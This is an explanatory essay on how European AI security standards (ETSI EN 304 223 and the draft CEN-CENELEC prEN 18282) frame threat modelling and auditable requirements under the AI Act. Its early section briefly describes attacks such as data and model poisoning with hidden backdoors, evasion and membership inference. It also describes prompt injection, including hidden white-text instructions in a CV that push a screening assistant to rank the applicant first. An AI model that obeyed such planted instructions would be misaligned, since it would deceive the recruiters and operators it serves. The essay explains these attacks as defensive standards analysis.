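# Threat modelling and auditable requirements in AI security standards

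## Standards, audits and attacks on AI systems: the basics

An AI security standard is a document that sets out how the people who build and run AI systems should protect them against attackers. As with standards for electrical plugs and child car seats, a committee agrees on the text, a recognised body publishes it, and a company that follows it can claim conformity. The company itself, a customer or an outside auditor then has to check the claim, using evidence they can inspect, such as records, test results and settings.

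Standards and audits work well for plugs, because a plug doesn't change from day to day and an auditor can settle most disputes by measuring it. AI systems are harder to audit because several of the attacks on them leave the software intact and the logs looking normal, so an auditor can't rely on inspecting either to find the damage. The central problem in AI security standards is how to write requirements that an auditor can still check.

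Most of the material comes from two European texts. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a finished standard, numbered EN 304 223. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) is a draft of cybersecurity specifications for AI systems, numbered prEN 18282, where "pr" marks a provisional text.

### The attacks

During training, an algorithm adjusts a machine-learning model's parameters, a very large set of numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model's outputs fit example data. An attacker can interfere with training, or attack the model through its inputs and outputs once it is in use.

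In *data poisoning*, the attacker plants malicious examples in the data the model learns from. For example, a spammer might open hundreds of mail accounts and mark his own adverts as "not spam" until the filter learns to let them through.

In *model poisoning*, the attacker instead tampers with a ready-made component, such as a pre-trained model that a company downloads and builds on. The component works normally until the attacker uses the backdoor hidden in it.

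In *evasion*, the attacker crafts an input that the model gets wrong, without changing the model. For example, a few stickers that any human driver would ignore could cause a car's vision system to classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

*Confidentiality attacks* take information out of the system, usually by studying its answers. There are three well-known kinds:

- *Model inversion* works back from a model's outputs to sensitive facts about its training data. A police artist who keeps redrawing a face until the witness says "that's him" ends up with a portrait of someone he has never seen.
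- *Membership inference* establishes whether one particular record was in the training data. A model trained on a clinic's patients tends to be more confident about files it has met before, so an insurer who holds somebody's file could find out that the person went to that clinic.
- *Model extraction* copies a model by putting a great many questions to it and training a second model on the answers. A rival cook could rebuild a restaurant's menu in the same way, by ordering every dish.

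The last two attacks target systems that act on written instructions, especially those built on large language models. In *direct prompt injection*, the attacker types instructions into the system to make it act against its intended use. For example, a customer might tell a car dealer's chatbot to ignore the price list and agree to sell him a car for one euro. In *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker hides the instructions in material that the system will read later, such as a web page or an e-mail. For example, a job applicant could use white text on the white background of his CV to instruct the screening assistant to rank him first, and a recruiter who opened the file would not see the instruction.

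Standards bodies define data poisoning differently. ETSI defines it as the introduction of malicious data into training datasets. The CEN-CENELEC draft also counts the poisoning of data that a system uses while it is running, including documents it retrieves before it answers. If an intruder slips a false document into a company's searchable files, that is data poisoning under the draft but not under ETSI's definition. If the document contains instructions, it is also indirect prompt injection. ETSI's list of terms has no entry for prompt injection, although its introduction names the indirect kind among the risks that set AI apart from traditional software. Two companies could therefore give an auditor different accounts of their protection against "data poisoning" and both be right by the text they follow. A threat model has to specify which events it covers, not just name the attack.

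### How they differ from ordinary software flaws

An ordinary software flaw is a mistake in the code. A programmer finds and corrects the line, releases a patch, and can usually write a test that the old version fails and the new one passes. None of the attacks above depends on such a mistake. The spam filter in the example runs exactly as its programmers wrote it, and the cook who orders every dish does only what any paying customer is allowed to do.

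The attacker exploits learned behaviour, which is spread over parameters that nobody wrote by hand, so there is no line of code to correct. The developer can retrain the model or put a filter around it, then test again. The test measures how often the attack succeeds over a number of tries, but it seldom proves that the vulnerability is gone. Language models are also vulnerable because they receive the operator's instructions and outside material as one stream of text, with no reliable way to distinguish the instructions they should follow from the rest.

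CEN-CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18282 states, as a principle of interpretation, that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks and that the document does not guarantee protection against every possible attack. Another principle covers techniques that are not yet mature or not available for every type of system. If a provider (the company that develops the system or puts its name on it) cannot reasonably attain such a technique, it can use another measure, as long as it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. This is sensible, since a standard that demanded immature techniques would be unworkable, but it means that auditors must sometimes judge whether a provider's justification is sound.

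AI systems still need ordinary security. A thief with an administrator's password can copy a model without clever queries. The CEN-CENELEC text leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards and covers only what is specific to AI, while the ETSI text includes a principle on securing the infrastructure and another on the supply chain.

### Who writes the standards

EU law recognises three European standards organisations: ETSI, CEN and CENELEC. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, began in telecoms and now has a technical committee called Securing Artificial Intelligence, which produced EN 304 223. CENELEC covers electrotechnical matters and CEN covers most other fields. Their members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of 34 countries, including Britain, Norway and Türkiye. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in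 June 2021, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. JTC 21's Working Group 5 drafted prEN 18282.

The international counterparts are ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, which publish jointly on information technology. Their standard on managing information security, ISO/IEC 27001, is the one a company's security department is most likely to know already. The European drafters borrow freely from ISO/IEC. For example, the definition of data poisoning in prEN 18282 is adapted from one in ISO/IEC 27090, a draft international standard.

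The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a United States government agency, publishes frameworks and technical reports for voluntary use. These include an AI Risk Management Framework and a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. ETSI lists both as useful reading but does not require them for conformance.

### Four kinds of document

The label on the cover matters, because it determines how far a text can bind anyone.

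A *Technical Report* only provides information. For example, *AI Act mapping and gap analysis to ETSI workplan* (ETSI, 2025), a Technical Report, states that it "contains no requirements". Its list of permitted verbs omits "shall", the word that marks a requirement.

A *Technical Specification* can contain requirements. The organisation's own committee can approve one without a vote of the national standards bodies, so it is quick to produce but has fairly little authority.

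National standards bodies vote on a *European Standard*, or EN. Each of them must then adopt the text as a national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. For EN 304 223, the deadline for both steps was 30 September 2026. These obligations apply to the standards bodies, and a company has to follow an EN only when a contract, a purchaser or a law requires it.

A *harmonised standard* is a European Standard with a legal status that standards bodies cannot confer by themselves. According to ETSI, it must respond to a specific request from the EU and be cited in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission explained that it sends the request, the standards body writes the text, and the Commission reviews the result. If satisfied, the Commission adopts a decision that publishes the standard's reference.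 From then on, a manufacturer that relies on the standard is presumed to comply with the legislation behind it, which lawyers call the presumption of conformity. A company can still comply in another way, but it must then demonstrate compliance in full itself.

So the same text can have quite different effects before and after it is cited. Readers of marketing material can easily miss this, because "European standard" and "complies with the AI Act" tend to appear close together there.

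### Who checks, and what they check

Conformity assessment means demonstrating that something meets specified requirements. The requirements may be exact or vague. CEN's *European Standards and conformity assessment*, a guide for committees that draft standards, includes a length of "2 m ± 5 cm" and the single word "safe" among its examples. The guide divides conformity assessment into five functions: selecting what to examine, gathering evidence, reviewing whether the evidence is adequate, deciding whether the requirements are met, and issuing a statement of conformity.

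In a first-party assessment, the maker checks its own product, as when a toy company tests its teddy bears and signs a declaration. In a second-party assessment, the customer checks it, as when a bank sends its security team to examine a supplier's chatbot before signing the contract. In a third-party assessment, an independent body checks it, and only this kind counts as certification. *Accreditation* is a national body's confirmation that a laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial. A *notified body* is an assessor that a national authority has designated to carry out the procedures for which EU law requires a third party. The AI Act has its own rules on which high-risk systems need one.

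CEN's neutrality principle requires drafters to write a standard so that any of the three parties could assess conformity with it, and the standard must not prescribe which of them does so. Rules about the assessment belong in a separate document. ETSI has made the same split for AI security. EN 304 223 contains the requirements, and a companion Technical Specification, TS 104 216, covers how to assess them. The companion was still in development when techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* appeared in January 2026.

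A fair first test for any requirement in a security standard is therefore whether second and third parties can check it, as well as the maker. They cannot if only the maker knows what a word like "adequate" was supposed to mean.

Assessments also differ in what they examine. An assessor can certify a *management system*, meaning how an organisation assigns responsibility, handles risks, keeps records and learns from mistakes. Or an assessor can examine a *product* to find out whether it meets its specification. An organisation with a good management system can still make a faulty product. The two kinds of assessment require different skills, and certifiers follow different standards for each, EN ISO/IEC 17021-1 for management systems and EN ISO/IEC 17065 for products, processes and services.

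A certificate for a management system shows that the organisation has a process for dealing with attacks, and is therefore weak evidence that any one AI system resists them. A test of one system is stronger evidence about that system, but its results can soon be out of date if the developer retrains the model. CEN-CENELEC's draft mostly covers the product. Its verification clause covers topics from poisoning resistance to acceptance criteria, and CEN-CENELEC has moved management systems to an annex of recommendations. EN 304 223 covers both the organisation and the system. Its first principle is about raising awareness of AI security threats and its ninth is about testing and evaluation, so an auditor who works from it has to examine both.

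### What the AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, bans some uses of AI and places its heaviest remaining duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applications or assess people's credit. Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, requires these systems to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

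The Article sets no threshold and prescribes no test, and the words "where appropriate" leave a provider to work out which measures its system needs. A standard is supposed to supply the missing detail. CEN-CENELEC repeats the list almost word for word in the scope of prEN 18282 and promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution is adequate. The draft's clause on measures goes through the five verbs for each of the five threats.

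The Article's list does not name prompt injection, though it can be read to include it as an input designed to make the model go wrong. CEN-CENELEC defines both direct and indirect prompt injection. But the clause on threats to generative AI fills only about one page of a draft of more than fifty, and the table of contents does not break it down by verb. That seems too little for the attack that most worries anyone who runs a chatbot or an AI agent.

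### Where the two texts stand

EN 304 223 began as a UK government code of practice. Hall's *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI* gives the history from the point of view of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. British and American cyber agencies wrote guidelines for secure AI development, and the department based its AI Cyber Security Code of Practice on them. In 2025, ETSI turned the code into a Technical Specification, TS 104 223, with a Technical Report, TR 104 128, as guidance on implementation. The specification then went through a consultation and a ballot of national standards organisations, and ETSI adopted the result as a European Standard on 8 December 2025. The British Standards Institution still takes part in these ballots after Brexit, which helps explain how a British government code could become a European standard.

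The finished text is sixteen pages long. It sets out 13 principles in five phases, from secure design to secure end of life, and covers AI systems generally, except those that academics build purely for research and will never deploy. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026) observes that the standard carries more weight than the specification it grew out of. This is true among standards bodies and in procurement, but the standard gives no presumption of conformity under the AI Act. The European Commission addressed its standardisation requests for the Act to CEN and CENELEC, in 2023 and June 2025, and the foreword to EN 304 223 mentions no request.

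prEN 18282 does answer a Commission request, so it is the text that could one day carry legal effect for cybersecurity. It is running late. According to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*, a catalogue entry for the draft, its submission to public enquiry was due in August 2025 and took place on 7 May 2026. The enquiry is the stage at which national bodies collect comments and vote. In Germany it ran from 15 May to 15 July, as DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows, and in Lithuania it closed a day earlier.

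The draft has made no visible progress since. In September 2026, Luxembourg's government quality portal, Portail Qualité, still listed it as under development. In early November, the project page of the German standards body DIN, *Artificial intelligence*, showed only the May text and gave no result of the enquiry. A company cannot truthfully claim today to "conform to EN 18282", because that standard does not exist, and the draft's cover warns readers not to refer to it as a European Standard.

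It is also uncertain whether prEN 18282 will go to a formal vote. *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains an exceptional measure that the two organisations adopted in October 2025 to speed up their AI standards. If they skip the usual formal vote after a positive enquiry, comments from the enquiry are held for the next version. If prEN 18282 takes that route, the first edition will probably stay close to the May draft, including its weaknesses. However, the Lithuanian Standards Board's project page, *prEN 18282*, still lists a formal vote among the remaining stages.

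The Commission has cited one standard, EN 18286, in the Official Journal, with effect from 14 October 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It was the first standard that CEN and CENELEC published in support of the Act (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026), but it is a quality management system standard, not a security standard. As of early November 2026, there was no sign that any AI security standard had been cited.

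The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postpones the duties for high-risk systems and cites the delay in standards as a reason. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those duties would have begun to apply. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields that the AI Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety law already covers.

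It is uncertain whether the security standard will be ready by then. iTeh Standards gives 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to citation. At the same pace, prEN 18282 would gain its legal effect around April 2027, leaving providers about seven months to apply it before the first deadline. Planning on this schedule would be risky, because the draft reached its enquiry more than eight months late.

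## Telling binding requirements from recommendations and examples

A company that claims to conform to a standard is claiming only that it meets the requirements. The claim can be true even if the company ignored every recommendation and example. Readers, writers and auditors of a standard therefore have to work out which sentences are binding, which depends on the verb in the sentence and the part of the document it appears in.

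### The verbs

The ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2, are the rulebook for people who draft international standards. CEN and CENELEC work from an adapted version, and ETSI has its own Drafting Rules, which give the main verbs the same meanings. A standard for ladders could use four of them:

- "The ladder shall carry 150 kg" is a requirement. A ladder that breaks at 140 kg does not conform.
- "The ladder should have rubber feet" is a recommendation. The committee thinks rubber feet are a good idea, but a ladder without them can still conform.
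- "The feet may be of any colour" is a permission.
- "A ladder can slip on wet tiles" states a possibility and asks nothing of anybody.

Ordinary English separates requirements from recommendations less strictly than standards do. A doctor who tells a patient he should stop smoking means it as more than a suggestion. Most people would also use "must" for a requirement, but ETSI bars the word from its documents except in direct quotation, and ISO keeps it for obligations that come from outside the document, such as a law. If a standard used both "must" and "shall" for requirements, lawyers would eventually argue about whether "must" was stronger.

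ETSI's list of permitted verbs includes "need not" but omits "may not", which can either forbid something ("visitors may not enter") or say that something might not happen ("visitors may not come").

The list also includes "will", which EN 304 223 mostly uses to describe the benefit the committee expects from a measure. For example, provision 5.1.1-2.1 recommends that organisations share news of AI threats through several channels, such as bulletins and newsletters, and adds that this "will ensure broad dissemination and understanding among the staff". This is a prediction, so an organisation has not broken a requirement if its staff don't read the newsletter.

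Searching a document for "shall" is a good start, but it can miss some binding requirements because the ISO rules allow a few substitutes, such as "is to" and "is required to", where "shall" does not fit.

### Notes, examples, annexes and references

Under the ISO rules, a note or an example can only give facts that help the reader. It cannot contain a requirement, a recommendation or a permission, and the standard has to remain usable without it. A drafter can test this by deleting every note and example and checking whether anything necessary is missing. The two exceptions are notes attached to definitions, which can regulate how people use the term, and footnotes to tables, which can contain requirements.

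One note in EN 304 223 comes close to breaking the ISO rule against putting requirements in notes. At the start of the principle on communication with users, ETSI writes that testing before deployment "is to be considered alongside the requirements below". A strict reader could take this as a requirement, since "is to" can stand in for "shall". The ambiguity has little practical effect because provision 5.2.5-2 already requires System Operators to test before deployment.

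The heading of an annex must state whether it is normative or informative. A normative annex has the same force as the main text. In prEN 18282, Annex A gives examples and is informative, while Annex D covers assets and is normative, so a provider who reads only the main clauses will miss text that counts towards conformity.

The normative parts of a document can contain recommendations as well as requirements, so a sentence with "should" in a normative annex is still only a recommendation. The reader has to check first whether the sentence is in a normative part and, if it is, then check the verb.

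References to other documents can also be normative or informative. A normative reference makes some of another document's content a requirement, while an informative reference is only suggested reading. For example, if a kettle standard required a plug that complies with the plug standard, nobody could conform without also obtaining the plug standard.

EN 304 223 lists 25 informative references and no normative ones, so a company can conform without reading any of them. They include ISO/IEC 27001 and even TS 104 216, the companion document on how to assess conformity.

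Provision 5.2.3-1 requires companies to follow secure software supply chain processes when they develop AI. One of the references for that principle is guidance from the American cybersecurity agency CISA on the software bill of materials, a list of every component in a program. Because the reference is informative rather than binding, a company without such a list can still conform if its processes are secure in some other way.

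### A close reading of EN 304 223

ETSI addresses most of the provisions to two roles. A *Developer* creates or adapts an AI model or system, and a *System Operator* deploys or maintains one within its own infrastructure. A bank that builds and runs its own fraud detector has both roles.

Each provision is a short numbered paragraph. Several mix a requirement with a recommendation, a reason or an example in the same typeface, so the reader has to separate them sentence by sentence.

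#### Analysing threats

Provision 5.1.3-1 says that Developers and System Operators "shall" analyse threats to their systems and manage the risks, which makes this a requirement. The next sentence uses "should", so it only recommends that threat modelling include regular reviews and address attacks specific to AI, "such as data poisoning, model inversion, and membership inference". The three attacks are examples within that recommendation. Under this provision alone, a hospital could analyse the risk of stolen passwords, never consider whether an outsider could use the model to identify its patients, and still conform.

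Another provision, 5.1.2-2, narrows the gap for poisoning by requiring AI systems to be designed to "withstand adversarial AI attacks". ETSI defines data poisoning as a type of adversarial attack, so a company that never considered poisoning would struggle to show that it had designed a system to withstand it. An auditor cannot make the same argument about the two confidentiality attacks, because ETSI defines model inversion as a privacy attack and does not define membership inference. The auditor therefore has a stronger case against a company that ignores poisoning than against one that ignores leaks of patient data, which the committee probably did not intend.

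The recommendation on regular reviews also has a related requirement, Provision 5.1.3-1.1, under which threat modelling must cover the risks that arise from new or changed settings. A company that changes its chatbot's configuration therefore has to consider the new risks. If researchers publish a new attack but the chatbot stays the same, revisiting the threat model is only a recommendation ("should").

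#### Limiting queries

Under provision 5.2.2-2, a Developer that offers an API to outsiders shall apply controls that mitigate attacks through it. An API is an interface through which one company's software can query another company's model. ETSI gives the example of limiting how often a customer can query the model, which would slow down model extraction, where an attacker uses many queries to copy a model.

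The provision requires the Developer to have controls that mitigate the attacks, and the rate limit is one example. An auditor who records a nonconformity just because there is no rate limit has misread the provision. The Developer might instead check the identity of every customer and cut off those whose queries look like an attempt to copy the model. A Developer with no controls at all does not meet the requirement.

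#### Keeping logs and reading them

Under provision 5.4.2-1, System Operators shall log system and user actions. Under provision 5.4.2-2, they should analyse the logs to check that the model still produces the desired outputs and to detect anomalies, including those that data poisoning might cause. An operator who keeps the logs but never analyses them still meets the requirement, because the second provision is only a recommendation.

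Investigators can still use the logs after an incident. But a system can conform to EN 304 223 without anyone watching it, so a buyer who wants the logs analysed has to require that in the contract.

#### A requirement inside an explanation

Provision 5.2.2-3 requires Developers to create separate environments for development and model tuning. ETSI says this matters for AI "because training data shall only be present in the training and development environments". This restriction applies to training data that is not based on publicly available data.

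The sentence presents its rule about training data as a reason, as if the rule already appeared elsewhere in the standard, though it does not. Because the verb is "shall", the rule is also a requirement, and a severe one. Read literally, it forbids a bank that trains a fraud detector on its customers' payments from keeping those payments in its accounts, which the bank has to do. The bank would argue that the sentence only explains the need for separate environments. The auditor would reply that ETSI reserves "shall" for requirements, and under the drafting rules the auditor has the better argument.

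The committee could have avoided the dispute by giving the rule its own number and limiting it to the copies of data that a Developer prepares for training. The explanation would then not have needed a "shall".

#### Minimums that do not bind

Public training data may already be poisoned, and ETSI notes that developers tend to discover this only after training, if at all. Provision 5.2.4-2 therefore requires Developers to document how they obtained the data, where it came from and how the model uses it. Provision 5.2.4-2.1 adds that the documentation "should include at a minimum" the source (such as a web page address) and the date and time of collection.

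The minimum is only a recommendation, because "should" comes before "at a minimum". A Developer who records "text from public news sites, collected in spring" has arguably met the requirement. If one of those sites later reports that an intruder altered some pages on 3 April, investigators could not tell from the record whether the training data includes the altered pages, because ETSI left the details they would need optional.

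Provision 5.1.3-2 has the same weakness. When Developers cannot resolve a threat, System Operators must be told and must pass the information on to the system's users. The provision uses only "should" for a detailed description of the risk, its possible impact and the recommended action, so a one-line warning could comply.

#### Overlapping provisions

Sometimes a recommendation covers something that is already required. Provision 5.2.4-3 recommends an audit log of changes to system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator or developer gives to a model. But provision 5.1.2-3 already requires Developers to create an audit trail that covers the lifecycle management of prompts, which would presumably have to record changes to them.

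A recommendation cannot cancel a requirement, so a Developer who keeps no such record cannot rely on the "should" in the later provision. A reader who finds a "should" therefore has to check for a "shall" on the same subject elsewhere.

A single sentence can also contain both "shall" and "should". Under provision 5.1.2-7, a company that works with an external provider "shall" carry out a due diligence assessment and "should" ensure that the provider adheres to EN 304 223. The company must therefore carry out the assessment, but it can conform to the standard even if the provider does not.

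### Counting the provisions

The totals depend on how provisions are counted. The table below counts each numbered provision in clause 5 once and sorts it by the verbs it contains. A conditional requirement, such as one that applies "if a Developer offers an API", still counts as a requirement. The table excludes headings and the note on testing.

| Principle | Provisions | Only "shall" | Only "should" | Both |
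|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Awareness of threats | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2. Design for security | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Threats and risks | 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4. Human responsibility | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 5. Assets | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 6. Infrastructure | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 7. Supply chain | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Documentation | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 9. Testing and evaluation | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 10. Communication with users | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
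| 11. Updates and patches | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 12. Monitoring | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 13. Disposal | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 72 | 45 | 23 | 4 |

Of the 72 provisions in EN 304 223, 49 contain at least one requirement and 23 contain none. ETSI (2025) also counted 72 when it announced the earlier Technical Specification, TS 104 223, and called them "trackable principles". A supplier that advertises "all 72 requirements of EN 304 223" has counted the recommendations as requirements.

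Counting words instead of provisions gives 59 uses of "shall" and 28 of "should". Neither method measures how much work each requirement takes. One "shall" in provision 5.2.2-5 requires companies to create, test and maintain both an incident management plan and a recovery plan, which could take a small team months. Another, in provision 5.2.4-1.2, requires Developers to release cryptographic hashes (short codes that let a recipient check that nobody has altered a file), which a programmer could do in an afternoon.

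How the requirements are distributed across the principles matters more than the totals. Every provision on the supply chain and on disposal contains a requirement, but 11 of the 15 provisions on human responsibility, testing and monitoring contain only recommendations. For example, developers must test a system before they release it, but using independent testers is only recommended, as is checking whether a model's answers would let a user work out its training data. Relying on recommendations here is a poor fit for attacks that leave few traces, because testing and monitoring are among the few ways to notice them.

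A committee can have good reasons to recommend a measure rather than require it. EN 304 223 is a baseline for small firms as well as large ones, and a shop with a simple chatbot may not be able to afford independent testers. But a claim of conformity is therefore better evidence that a company keeps records than that anyone is looking for attacks.

### Where the examples are

ETSI put most of its examples in a separate Technical Report, *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (TR 104 128, 2025). At 74 pages, the report is more than four times as long as the standard. It grew out of an implementation guide that the UK government published alongside its code of practice in January 2025.

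For each provision, the guide quotes the text, describes the threat behind it, suggests measures and lists further reading. It applies the measures to four kinds of AI project: a chatbot built on another company's language model, a fraud detector, a large model that a company develops and sells access to, and an openly available model that a small organisation develops. The examples include a hospital whose chatbot schedules appointments and a local council that uses one for planning applications.

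Provision 5.1.1-1.1 of the standard requires security training that fits each person's role, but gives no further detail. The guide adds detail through its chatbot example, in which engineers learn about secure coding and the weaknesses of AI, while risk officers learn threat modelling. The head of security studies governance and incident response, and the operations staff learn to maintain security controls on the live system. A company that has never run such training could start from this example.

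ETSI states that the examples are "not exhaustive or limitative" and that companies can use other solutions. The guide is a Technical Report, so it could not bind anyone anyway. But many of the suggested measures are worded as commands, such as "Provide role-specific AI security training", and in the chatbot example for provision 5.1.1-1, training "should cover at least the national guidelines". If someone copied those lines into a spreadsheet without the introduction, the result would look like a list of requirements.

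The guide also defines terms that the standard does not. Provision 5.1.1-1 of EN 304 223 requires companies to review their training material "regularly". In the guide, this ranges from continuous or daily review for high-risk cases to quarterly or annual review for lower-risk ones. ETSI gives this definition only for the purposes of the guide, so it does not bind an auditor applying the standard. But an auditor and a company that disagree about "regularly" would probably both turn to it, because ETSI has published little else on the point.

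### How examples gain force

There are several ways in which an example can start to work like a requirement while its formal status stays the same.

A contract is the simplest way to make the guide's text binding, because a buyer can copy any sentence into it and the supplier then has to follow that sentence. The obligation comes from the contract, so a supplier that breaks it could still truthfully claim conformity with EN 304 223. ETSI expects buyers to read the guide, since its scope mentions people who plan to purchase AI services.

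The distinction between requirements and examples also matters in testing. ETSI's guide does not cover how to verify conformity, but ETSI suggests using it to define test scenarios and develop a test plan, and hopes it will support specifications for future certification programmes. If a tester turns the guide's examples into test cases, a company that solved the problem in a different way may fail tests that don't fit its solution. The tester would have to check, for each failure, whether the company had missed the requirement or only departed from the example.

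ETSI has blurred the distinction between requirements and recommendations. Its guide states that companies follow the recommendations in TS 104 223 "unless they are not appropriate". This resembles "comply or explain", under which a company can depart from a provision if it has a good reason. EN 304 223 contains no such rule, and the guide, as a Technical Report, cannot add one. But an auditor who has read the guide may well ask a company why it did not follow a recommendation. The company can decline to answer and still conform, but it would be sensible to have an answer ready.

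### What the drafter has to choose

A committee that knows a good way to meet a requirement can make that method binding or give it as an example. Provision 5.2.2-2, on APIs, shows why the choice matters.

ETSI's wording leaves a Developer free to choose its controls. This suits a market in which one company sells a translation model to millions of people and another sells a medical model to six hospitals. But the provision gives no indication of how much mitigation is enough. The company and the auditor may disagree about it, and the text will not settle the matter. (How to write a requirement that an auditor can verify is a subject of its own.)

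The committee could instead have required a fixed limit, for example 1,000 queries per customer per day. Any auditor could check that in minutes. But an attacker could open fifty accounts and send 50,000 queries a day without any account exceeding the limit, and an attacker who uses prompt injection may need only one query. The Developer would pass the audit and could still have its model stolen, while a hospital with a legitimate need for 2,000 queries could not send them all. Requirements like this turn a standard into a checklist, which companies follow because the auditor will check each item, whether or not it stops the attack.

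Fixed details also go out of date quickly. The reference list in EN 304 223, which ETSI adopted in December 2025, includes both the second draft of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, from 2022, and the final version, from 2023. The old draft does no harm because the list is informative. If ETSI had made the draft a normative reference, companies would have had to follow a text that NIST had replaced nearly three years earlier.

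Examples are easier to update in a separate guide. The consultation and ballot for EN 304 223 took three months, and ETSI can revise a Technical Report without either. But someone has to keep the guide up to date, or it will no longer match the standard.

The guide's wording was already out of date when ETSI adopted EN 304 223. The May 2025 edition quotes the older Technical Specification, which required companies to review their training material regularly and update it "where necessary". ETSI dropped those two words from the new standard. A company that reviewed its course and found nothing to change had plainly met the old requirement, but an auditor applying the new one could ask why there was no update. A company working from the guide would not know about the change. The British documents face the same problem. Wired-Gov reported in January 2026 that the UK government would soon update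 its code to align with EN 304 223, and any guide to the old code would then need checking line by line.

Some examples belong in the binding text. An example of what a requirement covers is less risky there than an example of how to meet it, like the rate limit, because example methods age quickly and can crowd out better ones. Provision 5.2.1-4 requires companies to protect "sensitive data, such as training or test data" against unauthorised access. The examples prevent a long argument about whether confidential training data counts as sensitive, without forcing anyone to buy a particular product.

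By the same reasoning, the three attacks listed in provision 5.1.3-1 would be more useful in the requirement than in the recommendation. ETSI could have written that a threat analysis shall consider data poisoning, model inversion, membership inference and any other attack relevant to the system. The requirement would need "any other" because the three named attacks don't include prompt injection. A company whose model learned only from published weather records would have little to fear from membership inference and could address it in a sentence, while the hospital would have to take it seriously.

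## Deciding what every system must do and what depends on its risk

Suppose a hospital trains a model on patient records to predict who will need a second operation, and a weather company trains one on published national weather service measurements to predict rain. An attacker who uses membership inference on the hospital's model could find out that a particular person was a patient there. The same attack on the weather company's model would reveal that it was trained on particular readings, which anyone can download.

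A committee that wants to deal with membership inference can require every developer to test for it. Or it can require each developer to draw up a threat model and apply the controls that follow from it, in which case the hospital would run the test and the weather company would not.

### The case for one list

Buyers can compare suppliers more easily if all of them had to do the same things. If two suppliers have run the same membership inference test, the buyer can compare the results directly, but if one of them has instead written a paragraph on why it didn't need the test, the buyer has to judge that explanation. In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) describe the same difficulty for assessors. Without shared methods, every provider would have to invent its own proof that its system is adequate, and assessors could hardly compare cases. Bisconti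 and Galisai are arguing for standards in general, but a standard that leaves the choice of controls to each provider brings back part of the problem.

Audits against a list are also cheap, because the auditor knows beforehand what evidence to ask for and doesn't have to understand each client's business well enough to challenge its threat model. A small firm can work through a list even if nobody on its staff knows how to analyse threats.

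Most importantly, a list is hard to dismiss. A control costs money now and the attack may never happen, so a manager with a deadline has a motive to conclude that the attack isn't relevant. Experience usually corrects such mistakes, but a hospital that wrongly ruled out membership inference would probably never find out, because the attack consists of ordinary-looking queries.

### The case for following the risk

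The weather company would gain nothing from defending against membership inference, and some defences would do harm. Differential privacy, for example, adds random noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the model. This usually makes the model less accurate, so the company would probably get worse storm forecasts just to hide which public readings the model learned from. It would do better to spend the money on defending against data poisoning, since someone who tampered with the readings before training could distort the forecasts.

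A list also omits whatever the committee didn't think of, just as ETSI's three examples of attacks leave out prompt injection. A duty to analyse threats covers these omissions, as well as attacks that researchers discover after the standard is published.

Bisconti and Galisai similarly argue that how much control a standard requires over training data should depend on the system's impact. Many providers rely on data that others collected, so they think requiring complete control would block legitimate development, but that a standard must still address data governance if it is to make systems trustworthy.

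A risk-based rule leaves the provider to judge its own risk. The provider knows the system better than any auditor, but it also pays for the controls, and in the hospital's case the patients suffer if the judgement is wrong. The rule therefore needs limits on what the provider can decide, and the two European texts set quite different ones.

### Cost and risk tolerance in EN 304 223

ETSI provision 5.1.3-1.3 requires System Operators to apply controls to the risks they have identified. They may consider a range of factors, including the cost of the controls "in line with their corporate risk tolerance".

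Suppose the hospital discovers that outsiders could use its model to identify patients. A good defence would cost €200,000. The board has a high tolerance for risk, so it instead adds a line to the terms of use that forbids identifying patients. The hospital has applied a control after considering the cost, so an auditor who thinks the control is weak would struggle to show that the hospital has broken the provision.

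The word "corporate" makes this worse, because a company's risk tolerance normally describes the losses it is prepared to bear itself, and most of the harm here would fall on other people. The provision also covers only risks that the operator has identified, so an operator that looks less carefully has to apply fewer controls.

In ETSI's defence, every sensible risk decision takes cost into account. But ETSI could have required operators to write down their risk tolerance before the analysis and give a reason for each risk they accept. An auditor could then at least check whether the hospital had followed its own rule. The closest requirement in EN 304 223 is provision 5.1.2-1, which requires a company deciding whether to create an AI system to assess the security risks and mitigation strategies.

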